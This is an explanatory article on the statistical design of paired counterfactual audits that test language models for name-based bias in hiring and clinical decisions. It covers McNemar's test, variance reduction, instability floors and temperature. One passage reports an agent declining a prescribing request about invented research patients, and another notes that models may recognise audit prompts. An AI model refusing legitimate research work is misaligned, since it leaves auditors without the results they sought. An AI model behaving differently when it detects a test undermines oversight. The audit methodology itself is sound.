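# Statistical design of paired counterfactual audits of model decisions

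## What a paired audit compares

A paired counterfactual audit is an experiment on a system that makes decisions about people. The auditor gives the system the same case twice, with one detail changed, and checks whether the decision changes and in which direction. Researchers now run these audits on language models, the systems behind chatbots, to find out whether a model that screens job applicants or recommends medical care treats people differently by race, sex or another attribute.

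For example, an auditor might put the name Emily Walsh at the top of a résumé for a junior office job, send it to the model with the job posting, and ask whether to call the applicant for a phone interview, yes or no. The auditor then sends exactly the same text with the name Lakisha Washington instead. The résumé without its name is the *case*, and each named version is a *condition*. Condition 0, the reference, has the first name, and condition 1, the comparison, has the second. Either name can be the reference, but the choice determines the sign of every result that follows.

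A language model samples its answers, so it can answer the same question yes one time and no the next. One answer to one case under one condition is a *draw*. The auditor may take several draws per case and condition. R is the number of these draws, and N is the number of cases. A *pair* is one draw under each condition for the same case. A pair is *discordant* when one answer is yes and the other is no.

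If a model approves more white applicants than Black ones from a real pool, an auditor cannot tell from the approval rates alone whether the difference comes from the model or from the applicants' qualifications. Pairing addresses this by describing the qualifications in the same words in both applications.

### From employers to language models

Social scientists developed the design to study human decision-makers. *Experimental Methods for Assessing Discrimination*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, describes housing audits in which two trained testers, one Black and one white, presented matching finances and histories to the same landlord or estate agent. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran the first such national audit in 1977, in 40 metropolitan areas. But no two testers match in accent, height and manner, and the economist James Heckman and others argued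 that such differences might account for part of the gap in how testers were treated.

Correspondence experiments use written applications instead of human testers. British researchers began using them in about 1970. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, randomly assigning each résumé a distinctively white or distinctively Black name. In their 2003 working paper on the same experiment, they reported callback rates of 10.1 percent for résumés with white names and 6.7 percent for those with Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a similar experiment with over 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered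 the chance of being contacted by 2.1 percentage points.

Neither team could send one employer the same résumé under two names, because the employer would have noticed. Bertrand and Mullainathan usually sent four different résumés to each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose which résumé of each grade got the Black name. Kline and colleagues sent each job up to four pairs of applications, normally with a day or two between pairs, and drew the work histories at random. The two applications in such a pair differ in content, and those differences average out only over many random assignments.

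Audits of language models don't have this constraint. A model that receives each request in a fresh conversation has no record of the last one, so the auditor can submit identical text under both names as often as the budget allows. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) was an early application of the method to these models. The study used the files of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. The researchers made eight versions of each file, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, by replacing names, pronouns, titles and colleges. Eight models rated the files from 1 to 5. They gave the female versions moderately higher ratings than the male ones, and generally rated the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions above the white ones.

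### The probabilities and the table

Because answers vary from draw to draw, the natural way to describe a model's treatment of a case is by probabilities. Let p0 be the probability that the model answers yes to a given case under condition 0, and p1 the probability that it answers yes under condition 1. The *case-level effect* is the difference between them:

δ = p1 − p0

Suppose the model would accept the résumé 80 percent of the time under the name Emily Walsh and 70 percent of the time under Lakisha Washington. Then δ is −0.10, meaning the second name lowers the applicant's chance of acceptance by ten percentage points. The *average directional effect* is the mean of δ over all cases, with the signs kept, so a résumé with δ = −0.10 and another with δ = +0.10 average to zero.

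An auditor never sees p0 and p1, only yeses and noes. With one draw per condition, every pair falls into one of four cells. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, provide a full-sized example. They built 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles for real US job postings, identical within each pair except for a distinctively white or distinctively Black name, and had fourteen models answer yes or no to a phone interview. The results for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of 2023, look like this when the white name is condition 0:

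| | Black name (condition 1): yes | Black name (condition 1): no |
|---|---|---|
| White name (condition 0): yes | both yes, about 21,200 | b = 953 |
| White name (condition 0): no | c = 443 | both no, about 1,400 |

Gao and colleagues report b, the number of pairs in which only the reference version got a yes, and c, the number in which only the comparison version did. The numbers of pairs with two yeses and with two noes follow roughly from the model's overall yes rate of 91 percent. These matching pairs make up more than nine in ten of the total and contribute nothing to the difference between the names, so McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired decisions, uses only b and c.

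Two summaries come out of the table. One is the *flip rate*, the share of pairs that are discordant whatever their direction: (b + c) / N, here 1,396 out of 24,024, or 5.8 percent. The other is (c − b) / N, which estimates the average directional effect. The reason takes one line of algebra. For a single case with two separate draws, the probability of landing in cell c is p1(1 − p0) and the probability of landing in cell b is p0(1 − p1). Subtract the second from the first, and the products cancel:

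p1(1 − p0) − p0(1 − p1) = p1 − p0 = δ

In the invented example above, the model would produce a type b pair with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and a type c pair with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The second probability minus the first is −0.10, which equals the résumé's δ. One pair provides very little information about that résumé's δ, but the random part averages out over thousands of résumés.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the Black name changed the yes rate by (443 − 953) / 24,024, or −2.12 percentage points. Gao and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and report +2.12, so a reader comparing audits has to check the order of subtraction. They also call the gap larger than the one Kline and colleagues found among human employers, which they give as 1.6 points. But Kline and colleagues' headline figure is 2.1 points, which would make the two gaps about equal.

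The housing researchers had already used the same two summaries under other names. *Experimental Methods for Assessing Discrimination* defines *gross adverse treatment* as the share of visits in which the white tester fared better (b / N), and *net adverse treatment* as that share minus the share in which the other tester fared better. The two can differ widely. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, nearly 9 percent of employers favoured the white applicants and about 3.7 percent favoured the Black ones, so the net figure was 5.1 points.

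### Three questions an audit may ask

People who commission an audit often want to know whether the model "is biased", and that can mean at least three things.

The average directional effect measures whether the model favours one group on average. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the white names. For GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, Gao and colleagues counted 871 pairs in which only the white name got a yes and 904 in which only the Black name did. The average directional effect was +0.14 points, too small to distinguish from zero even with 24,024 pairs.

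When the name changed, GPT-5.4-mini gave a different answer in 1,775 pairs, a flip rate of 7.4 percent, which is higher than GPT-3.5-turbo's. Perhaps the name helps some applicants and hurts others about equally. Kline and colleagues found a similar pattern among human employers. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but some firms favoured men and others women, and the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies. An audit that looked only at the average would have missed that individual applicants lost interviews because of their sex.

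Another possible explanation for the 1,775 discordant pairs is that some of the answers would have differed even if the auditor had sent the same name twice. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinical model that was given identical patient descriptions twice, with signs of a heart attack in the test results, and recommended intensive care only the first time. The *instability floor* is the rate at which two draws disagree when case and condition both stay the same. An auditor can measure it only by rerunning unchanged cases.

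Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that one draw per condition is enough to test for an average lean across many independent cases, but estimating δ for a particular case requires repeated draws under both conditions. Gao and colleagues took one answer per profile, with sampling randomness set to its minimum. Their data are well suited to testing for an average lean, but cannot be used to determine how many of GPT-5.4-mini's 1,775 flips come from the names.

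### Changing a string and changing a person

The counterfactual question about a real applicant is how the employer would have treated her had her race been different. If Lakisha Washington had been white, she might also have grown up in another neighbourhood, gone to another school, held other jobs and sent in a different résumé. A paired audit instead holds all of that fixed and changes only one string of text. *Experimental Methods for Assessing Discrimination* points out that experimenters cannot assign race to a person, so experiments of this type vary *apparent* race. The formal definition of counterfactual fairness relies on a structural causal model, a set of equations for how a person's attributes influence one another. Bellibatlu and colleagues have no such model in their audit, so they take the stricter view that swapping a descriptor tests only whether the decision is invariant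 to the string.

A reader can also infer more than race from a name. Bertrand and Mullainathan conceded that their results concern, strictly speaking, the "racial soundingness of names", and they worried that employers might infer a poor background from a name like Latoya. To check, they used Massachusetts birth records to find the education levels of mothers of children with each name. If employers had been reacting to class, the names with better-educated mothers should have drawn more callbacks, but the correlation was negative within each of the four race and sex groups. The test is rough, since each female name appeared on only about 200 applications and each male name on about 70.

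The National Research Council's chapter, which discusses a 2002 version of the study, objects that people with distinctive names may differ from the rest of their group, and that comparing the distinctive names with one another does not address this. The working paper's own figures give the objection some support. Of the white girls who had one of the experiment's names, 91.7 percent had a mother with at least a high-school education, compared with 83.9 percent of all white girls. Kline and colleagues, with many more applications, could not reject the hypothesis that individual first names make no difference within a race and sex group, and concluded that the names mainly convey race and gender.

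That is fairly reassuring about human recruiters, but it does not carry over to a language model, which learned its associations from text and may link a name to a class, a region or a country of origin in ways that no recruiter would. Gaebler and colleagues checked part of this by asking the models to state the race and gender of each invented applicant. In most cases, the answers matched the intended group more than 90 percent of the time. So the names conveyed the group, though they may have conveyed other things as well.

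Even the format of the text can matter. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe each patient in a single line, with the same slots and the same number of words in every condition. They do this because an earlier version also used a different line structure for patients with limited English, which would have mixed any effect of language with an effect of layout. They also specify control conditions that contain a sham attribute or a rare word, to see how much the model reacts to any change in wording.

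A name swap can also miss discrimination. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a screening system that deletes names and pronouns before it rates anyone. An audit by name would correctly find that names had no effect, yet the system could still mark applicants down for the race or gender that the rest of the file suggests. This could happen in practice, since a simple statistical classifier could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the Texas applications after the researchers had removed names, pronouns and other obvious markers.

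A name swap can show that the name altered the model's decisions, but not which association with the name caused the change or how the model treats the group in general. Evidence that the name mattered may still carry legal weight. Kline and colleagues note that an employer whose decision to contact an applicant depends on perceived race or sex has nominally violated the US Civil Rights Act, whatever the motive, although they think it unclear whether audit statistics would be enough to win a case.

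## Paired cases compared with separate samples

The simplest paired audit sends every case to the model twice, once under each condition, and takes one draw each time. An auditor could instead split the cases at random into two groups and use only one condition in each. With a budget of 1,000 model calls, the paired design covers 500 résumés, each sent once under the name Emily Walsh and once under Lakisha Washington. Separate samples cover 1,000 résumés, half under each name. Either way, the auditor subtracts one yes rate from the other. Over many repetitions both designs would give the correct average directional effect, but they differ in how far the estimate from a single audit is likely to be from it.

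### What pairing removes

Count a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and let m0 and m1 be the averages of p0 and p1 over all the cases the auditor might have used. The *variance* of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. For one answer to a randomly chosen case under condition 0, the variance is m0(1 − m0), and it has two parts:

m0(1 − m0) = average of p0(1 − p0) + variance of p0 across cases

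The first part comes from sampling the answers. A résumé with p0 = 0.8 gets a "no" one time in five, and nothing in the résumé determines which time. The second part comes from differences in strength between résumés.

If each condition gets its own N cases, all of this scatter enters the comparison, since one group may happen to contain better résumés:

variance of the difference = [m0(1 − m0) + m1(1 − m1)] / N

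In a paired design, a strong résumé raises both yes rates at once, and its strength cancels when the auditor subtracts. The *covariance* of p0 and p1 measures how closely they rise and fall together from case to case. The two draws in a pair share nothing except the case, so the covariance of the two answers equals the covariance of the two probabilities. The variance per pair falls by twice that amount:

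variance of the difference = [m0(1 − m0) + m1(1 − m1) − 2 Cov(p0, p1)] / N

Putting the two-part formula into this one gives what remains for each pair:

average of p0(1 − p0) + average of p1(1 − p1) + variance of δ across cases

Pairing removes the differences in strength between cases. It does not reduce the randomness of either draw or any variation in how the name affects different cases.

Suppose the name has no effect, and the model accepts half the résumés 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. With separate samples, the variance of the estimated effect is (0.25 + 0.25)/N = 0.50/N. The acceptance probability p has a variance of 0.16 across résumés, so pairing subtracts twice that, 0.32/N, and leaves 0.18/N. An auditor with separate samples would need about 2.8 times as many model calls for the same precision. The 0.18 is the average of 2p(1 − p), the instability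 floor.

If the model accepts every résumé with probability one half, the covariance is zero and pairing does not make the estimate more precise. More generally, pairing helps little when the model rates the cases about equally, or when its sampling is so random that the decision hardly depends on the case. Pairing would make the estimate less precise only if the covariance were negative, meaning that résumés accepted more often than average under one name tended to be accepted less often than average under the other.

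### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar published his test for paired yes-or-no data in 1947. If the average directional effect is zero, a discordant pair is equally likely to fall in either direction. Given b + c discordant pairs, b then has the same distribution as the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The test does not use concordant pairs, which add equally to both yes rates.

The exact version of the test adds up the coin-toss probabilities of every split at least as uneven as the one observed. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) illustrate it in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* with 21 children whose airways doctors checked before and after a stem cell transplant. One child had over-reactive airways only before the transplant, and seven had them only afterwards. The probability of at most one head in eight tosses is 9/256, or 0.035. Doubling it to allow for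 an uneven split in either direction gives p = 0.070.

The chi-squared version replaces the coin-toss calculation with an approximation:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

For the children this is 36/8 = 4.5, and p = 0.034. So the same eight discordant pairs are significant at the 5 percent level with one version and not with the other.

To compare the versions, Fagerland and colleagues calculated false positive rates for 9,595 scenarios with between 10 and 100 pairs. At a nominal 5 percent, the exact test's rate averaged only 2 percent. A common variant of the chi-squared test, which subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it, was just as cautious. The plain chi-squared test averaged 4.3 percent and never exceeded 5.4 percent. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both cautious versions in any situation, because an unnecessarily strict test misses real effects. They recommend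 the mid-p test, a compromise that subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. For the children, that gives 0.070 − 0.031 = 0.039. The choice of test matters in an audit of a few dozen cases but makes very little difference in one with hundreds of discordant pairs.

Concordant pairs drop out of the test statistic, but an auditor still has to count them because the effect size is (c − b) / N, and N includes them. They also affect how easily an audit can detect a given effect. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016), in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, point out that power falls as the discordant share of the pairs approaches one. Results for two of the models that Gao, Jiang and Yan tested illustrate why. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B each gave a yes to only the Black name in 249 more pairs than to only the white name, so the estimated effect is the same,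 about one percentage point. But χ² is 28 for DeepSeek-V3.1, which had 2,219 discordant pairs, and 46 for Qwen3.5-397B, which had 1,335.

McNemar's test handles two conditions and two possible outcomes. For audits with more than two conditions, Vuolo and colleagues give power formulas for an extension called Cochran's Q test. They use the Stuart–Maxwell test for decisions with more than two unordered outcomes, such as reject, hold or interview.

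### Fourteen models and one human benchmark

Gao and colleagues used about 6,000 entry-level postings, with four pairs per posting, and showed the model each profile in a new conversation. For GPT-3.5-turbo, where b = 953 and c = 443, the calculation is short:

χ² = (953 − 443)² / (953 + 443) = 260,100 / 1,396 = 186

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level, so chance is not a plausible explanation for this gap. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance of the estimate, follows from the same counts:

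standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² / N] / N

This gives a standard error of 0.15 percentage points and a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.82 to 2.43 points in favour of the white names. Gao and colleagues obtained the same interval by resampling whole postings, so dependence between pairs from the same posting had little effect on the interval here.

The standard error that separate samples of the same size would have given can be estimated from the published yes rates. GPT-3.5-turbo had a yes rate of 91 percent, so with 24,024 different applicants under each name, the standard error would have been √(2 × 0.91 × 0.09 / 24,024), or 0.26 points. The table applies both formulas to all fourteen models. The effect is the yes rate for Black names minus the yes rate for white names, in percentage points, and the last column is the variance with separate samples divided by the variance with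 pairs. The last two columns are approximate because the published yes rates are whole percentages.

| Model | Yes rate | b | c | Effect | Standard error, paired | Standard error, separate | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | +0.67 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 21.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | +0.16 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | +0.61 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 13.2 |
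| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | +0.70 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | +1.04 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 9.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | +1.60 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 7.8 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | +0.40 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 7.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | +0.37 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | +1.04 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | +0.14 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 4.6 |
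| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | +0.35 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | +3.01 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 3.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | −2.12 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 2.8 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | +0.16 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 1.9 |

Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured the Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B, and the other four had no detectable gap. With paired data, ten of the fourteen gaps are significant when each model is tested on its own at the 5 percent level. With separate samples of the same size, only five of those ten would have been large enough to detect. The gaps for GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-31B, all between 0.6 and 0.7 points, would have been missed because the standard error would have been about 0.46.

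The gain from pairing varies widely between models. Gemma-4-31B gave the same answer to both versions in nearly 98 percent of pairs, and matching the precision of the paired design with separate samples would take about 22 times as many calls. For GPT-oss-120b, pairing only halved the variance.

A second comparison, between male and female names on 48,048 pairs per model, showed the same pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and ten of the twelve other models favoured women, with the largest gap, 5.80 points, in Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues interpret the two results as a reversal between model generations, and suggest that later training to correct models' behaviour caused it. The direction of the gaps in the newer models is well supported. But the older generation consists of one model, and the audit did not vary how any model was trained, so the explanation remains a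 guess.

GPT-oss-120b accepted 13 percent of applicants in the race comparison and 45 percent in the sex comparison, although the instructions and postings were the same. Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference. A shift of that size between runs would invalidate an audit that submitted all the white names one week and all the Black names the next. Pairing protects against such shifts only if the auditor submits both versions of a case close together in time and with the same settings.

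The human benchmark of 1.6 points appears to be a mistake. Gao and colleagues describe it as the gap "after conditioning on employer-by-occupation fixed effects", that is, comparing only applications for the same kind of job at the same company. But in the original study, Kline and colleagues' regression estimate of the gap is 2.05 points, with a standard error of 0.17. Comparing within companies could hardly lower it to 1.6, because almost every company received equal numbers of applications with white and Black names.

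The original does give figures of 1.6 points, but for other quantities. One is the reduction in the contact rate for white applicants who listed membership of an LGBTQ club. Another is an estimate of how much the racial gap varies between companies. A third is the racial gap for one baseline group in a regression that also separates applicants by sex, age and other details. Any of these might be the source of the mistake. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap exceeds the correct figure by only 0.07 points, well within the margin of error.

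### One case twice, or two similar units

Much of the statistical literature on "matched pairs" concerns a different design. In a medical or development trial, researchers may pair two similar patients or villages and toss a coin to decide which one gets the treatment. Each patient or village gets only one condition. *Variance identification and efficiency analysis in randomized experiments under the matched-pair design* (Imai, 2008) shows that pairing in such a trial also reduces the variance by twice a covariance, divided by the number of pairs. But the covariance is between one unit's outcome with treatment and its partner's outcome without, so the gain depends on how well the researchers matched the units. In a model audit, the two halves of a pair are the same case, which goes through both conditions, so no coin toss is necessary.

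The hiring experiments with human employers fall between paired cases and separate samples, because each employer saw both groups of names but on different résumés. The results of Kline and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much pairing helped. They put one white and one Black name in every pair of applications but assigned sex at random, so a job could get anywhere from zero to eight female applicants. For the same applications, the standard error was 0.17 points for race and 0.30 points for sex. Separate samples of this size would also give about 0.30. Having both races at every job therefore cut the variance by about two-thirds, even though the résumés differed.

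Some of the warnings about matched-pair trials that the economist David McKenzie gives in the World Bank's *Why I am now more cautious about using or recommending matched pair randomization* do not apply to model audits. Pairs matched to predict one outcome may be poorly matched for another, but this can't happen when both halves of the pair are the same file. McKenzie's main worry is participants who drop out. If 10 of 100 pairs lose both members and 20 lose one, 20 percent of the participants are missing, but excluding every incomplete pair removes 30 percent of the sample.

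The equivalent in a model audit is an answer that is neither yes nor no. Gao and colleagues exclude such answers. An auditor can usually send the request again, but should first count the failures under each condition. If a model more often refuses to assess applicants under one name than under another, that is a difference in treatment, which an analysis of only the complete pairs would miss.

### Objections from human audits

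Researchers who study human employers disagree about whether to send matched applications. Lahey and Beasley (2016), in *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies*, accept that pairs greatly increase power in small studies and show unequal treatment in a way the public can easily understand. Their main concern is that an employer who sees both applications will compare them. A recruiter who would have passed over Lakisha Washington without much thought may hesitate when an equally qualified Emily Walsh is in the same pile. The experiment would then measure less discrimination than a real applicant faces.

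Extra applications can also change the competition for the job. Lahey and Beasley note that when an employer has only a few interviews to give out, a mild preference may have large consequences. Two equally good applicants might both have got an interview in a smaller pool, but when the experiment adds more candidates, the employer has to choose between them. This works in the opposite direction from the first concern, so the net error is hard to predict. Four invented résumés probably do little harm among hundreds of real ones, but four strong ones in a pool of twenty qualified applicants could distort both the result and the employer's hiring. They could also give the employer a false idea of who is looking for work.

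Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2018), in *To Match or Not to Match?*, add the risk that an employer will notice the experiment. They argue that the statistical choice between designs depends largely on how often the same employer would give both testers the same answer. High concordance favours pairs, as the algebra above implies. They also advise researchers to consider how many employers, landlords or schools exist to be tested and how many they have the resources to contact, since a matched design gets two results from each.

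Most of these objections depend on one decision-maker seeing both applications. They don't apply when a model sees each version in a fresh conversation, retains nothing between conversations, and can accept any number of applicants. If an auditor puts both versions into one prompt, the model can compare them, and the auditor is then studying a different kind of decision.

The gain from pairing still depends on concordance, as the results for GPT-oss-120b illustrate. A model may also recognise a test from a single prompt, without seeing the twin. The names in Gao and colleagues' audit come from published lists in well-known discrimination studies, which may be in a model's training text. Separate samples would have the same problem, so this risk is a reason to use different names and more realistic files.

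Lahey and Beasley also criticise early matched audits for relying on very few résumé templates, perhaps eight, so the results applied only to applicants who resembled them. A model auditor can make the same mistake by running five résumés thousands of times. A paired design can avoid this by varying the schools, jobs and skills from pair to pair.

### When the system remembers

Some AI systems keep information between requests. An agent working through a recruiter's inbox may store notes on every applicant, and a chatbot may carry facts from one conversation into the next. The first version of a case can then influence the decision on the second. Statisticians call this *carry-over*, and it brings back the objections to pairing that a fresh conversation for each version would otherwise remove.

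In the earlier example, the model accepts the résumé 80 percent of the time under the name Emily Walsh and 70 percent of the time under Lakisha Washington, so the true effect is −10 points. Suppose the model always rejects the second copy it sees as a duplicate. If the auditor randomises which name goes first, each name is rejected as a duplicate half the time, and the acceptance rates fall to 40 and 35 percent. The audit then finds an effect of −5 points, half the true size.

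Now suppose the agent finds its earlier decision in its notes and repeats it. Both names then have a yes rate of 75 percent, no pair is discordant, and the audit finds no effect. Randomising the order treats the two names symmetrically, but it does not recover the true effect in either example.

The best remedy is for the auditor to save the agent's state, give each version of the case to a separate copy restored from that state, and then discard both copies. The copies have the same history and each sees only one version, so the paired design works as before. This requires access that an outside auditor of a commercial product may not have. Opening a new chat window is not enough if the memory is tied to the user's account.

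If a reset is impossible, the auditor can randomise the order of the two versions of each case and compare only the answers to the version the system saw first. In both examples above, this gives the correct −10 points on average. But each case now contributes only one answer, so the samples are separate and the comparison loses the precision of pairing. The second answers are still useful for checking whether the first version affects the answer to the second. It does if the yes rate for a name depends on whether that name came first or second. Earlier applicants with other résumés may affect even the first answers, so the auditor should mix the names throughout the sequence rather than run one group before the other.

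## Rerunning an unchanged case, and the effect of temperature

Some of GPT-5.4-mini's 1,775 discordant pairs in Gao and colleagues' audit might have differed even if the name had stayed the same. To find out how many, an auditor has to send each case several times under the same name.

### Measuring the instability floor

Suppose the auditor sends Emily Walsh's résumé ten times and gets seven yeses and three noes. Ten draws form 45 different pairs. Each of the seven yeses disagrees with each of the three noes, so 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 47 percent. For R draws of which k are yes, the calculation is:

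estimated disagreement = k(R − k) / [R(R − 1) / 2]

The estimate of the instability floor is the average of this figure over all cases. Putting the observed share of yeses straight into 2p(1 − p), which gives 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 percent, produces an estimate that is too low on average, because it also compares each draw with itself. The expected result is (R − 1)/R times the true floor, or half of it with two draws per case.

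Each draw appears in nine of the 45 comparisons, so the comparisons are not independent. A confidence interval for the floor should therefore come from resampling whole cases.

The floor can also differ between the two conditions. At the earlier acceptance rates of 80 percent for Emily Walsh and 70 percent for Lakisha Washington, two draws disagree 32 percent of the time under the first name and 42 percent under the second. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend rerunning both conditions, mixing their calls in random order, and recording the time of each call.

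Comparing the overall yes rate between runs does not measure the floor. If a model accepts each of 100 résumés with probability one half, each run produces about 50 yeses, but any two runs disagree on about half the résumés. Bellibatlu and colleagues make this point about an earlier medical audit by Omar and colleagues, who ran 100 vignettes five times on nine models. They found no significant difference between the repetitions, but individual patients could still have received different recommendations each time.

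### Ten reruns of a clinical agent

In September 2026, Bellibatlu and colleagues published floors for an agent that takes an invented patient through triage, test ordering, reassessment, prescribing and documentation. They ran sixteen patient vignettes ten times each, with nothing changed, and scored six yes-or-no actions. That gave 4,320 comparisons between draws for their main model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The model disagreed with itself in 374 of them, a pooled floor of 8.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.6 to 11.7. The floor varied widely between actions:

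| Action | Disagreements out of 720 | Floor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate to intensive care | 16 | 2.2% | 0 to 6.7 |
| Prescribe any opioid | 18 | 2.5% | 0 to 6.2 |
| Refer the patient | 54 | 7.5% | 0 to 16.7 |
| Rate as high acuity (urgent) | 55 | 7.6% | 0 to 17.1 |
| Admit to hospital | 102 | 14.2% | 5.1 to 24.2 |
| Advise caution with controlled substances | 129 | 17.9% | 6.4 to 29.6 |

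The agent made the same decision all ten times in 75 of the 96 combinations of a vignette and an action. All the disagreement came from the other 21, where two draws disagreed about 40 percent of the time, not far from the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. The overall rate of 8.7 percent therefore reflects frequent disagreement in a minority of combinations, rather than a small amount of variation in every decision.

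Five more models had pooled floors ranging from 2.5 percent (Qwen3 4B) to 23.7 percent (Phi-3 mini). These two are the smallest models in the panel whose sizes are public, so size does not explain the ranking. Neither does the developer, or whether the model ran on a hosted service or on the researchers' own computer. Each model ran at its own default settings, which may account for some of the differences.

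The study is small, and its pooled floor varied with the vignettes used. An earlier pass with four vignettes gave 13.6 percent. Subsets of 4, 8 and 12 of the final sixteen vignettes gave 3.9, 6.2 and 9.4 percent, and the full set gave 8.7 percent. The researchers chose the vignettes to include both clear and borderline patients. A set with more borderline patients would probably have a higher floor, so the 8.7 percent describes these sixteen cases and not patients in general.

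The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Claude Sonnet model through Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running agents, which did not let them set or see the temperature. They could not record either model's sampling settings or independently confirm which models had answered.

The noisiest action was deciding whether to advise caution with controlled substances. The prompt gave no criteria for this, so the model may have interpreted the question differently from one draw to the next. Without this action, the pooled floor falls to 6.8 percent. Disagreements can also build up during a run because the agent's later prompts depend on its earlier decisions. For example, a disagreement about prescribing may have started at triage.

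In a pilot, the same researchers took one draw for each of four vignettes under each condition and compared 24 decisions. Six decisions flipped when the description changed from their reference patient to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and five flipped when the description did not change. Without the unchanged rerun, the six flips might have looked like evidence of bias.

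The researchers then found that the two supposedly identical runs had used different prompts at the prescribing step. The model had declined the first request, and the reissued prompt added text explaining that the patients were invented. The five flips therefore include any effect of that added text. A rerun gives a valid floor only if every character of the prompt stays the same.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found a similar range on another medical task. They had four open-weight models assess six patients in acute pain, with five draws per prompt. The floor for recommending a strong opioid ranged from 1.7 to 17.9 percent. For Gemma 3 12B, it was 17.9 percent when the prompt stated the patient's race and sex, but 8.3 percent when the prompt gave only a name. With six patients, the difference could be due to chance,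 but it is a reason to measure the floor with the audit's exact wording.

A low floor doesn't show that a model has good judgement. Llama 3.2 3B's pain ratings had a floor of zero because the model gave each case one fixed rating, regardless of who the patient was.

### What temperature does

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. For every possible next token it computes a score called a *logit*, and the software converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature, T, enters at this step: the software divides each logit by T before the conversion. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, gives the general formula. If the answer is a single token and only "yes" and "no" have any real chance, the formula depends only on the gap g between their logits:

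g = logit of "yes" − logit of "no"

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

A gap of zero gives a probability of 50 percent at any positive temperature. Lowering T moves every other probability further from 50 percent. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the higher logit, a method called *greedy decoding*.

Suppose changing the name lowers the gap by 0.6 for each of two résumés. The gap falls from 0.5 to −0.1 for the borderline résumé and from 3.0 to 2.4 for the strong one.

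| Temperature | Borderline résumé: p0, p1 | δ | Strong résumé: p0, p1 | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62%, 48% | −15 points | 95%, 92% | −4 points |
| 0.7 | 67%, 46% | −21 points | 99%, 97% | −2 points |
| 0.2 | 92%, 38% | −55 points | 100%, 100% | 0 |
| 0 | 100%, 0% | −100 points | 100%, 100% | 0 |

At T = 1, the new name lowers the borderline applicant's chance of an interview by 15 percentage points, and at T = 0 she always loses the interview because the gap has crossed zero. The strong applicant's chance falls by about four points at T = 1, but at T = 0 the auditor finds no difference for her, however many times they repeat the audit.

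Services often combine temperature with *nucleus* or *top-p sampling*, which keeps only the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 95 percent and T = 1, the strong résumé's "yes" has a probability of 96 percent under the first name, so the software drops "no" and accepts the applicant every time. Under the second name, "yes" has a probability of 92 percent, so "no" can still be sampled. The measured effect grows from four points to eight, although the model's logits are the same. An audit should therefore report the threshold along with the temperature.

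### The case for and against auditing at temperature 0

The main argument for temperature 0 is that it requires fewer model runs. Ideally, the model makes the same decision every time it sees the same text, so one draw per condition is enough, and every discordant pair is due to the changed text. The auditor can then use all the available runs on new cases instead of repeated draws.

In practice, setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues reran the four models on their own computer five times at that setting. Three gave the same answer to each case every time. Phi-3 mini's floor fell from 23.8 to 2.7 percent, and the researchers could not explain the remaining disagreement.

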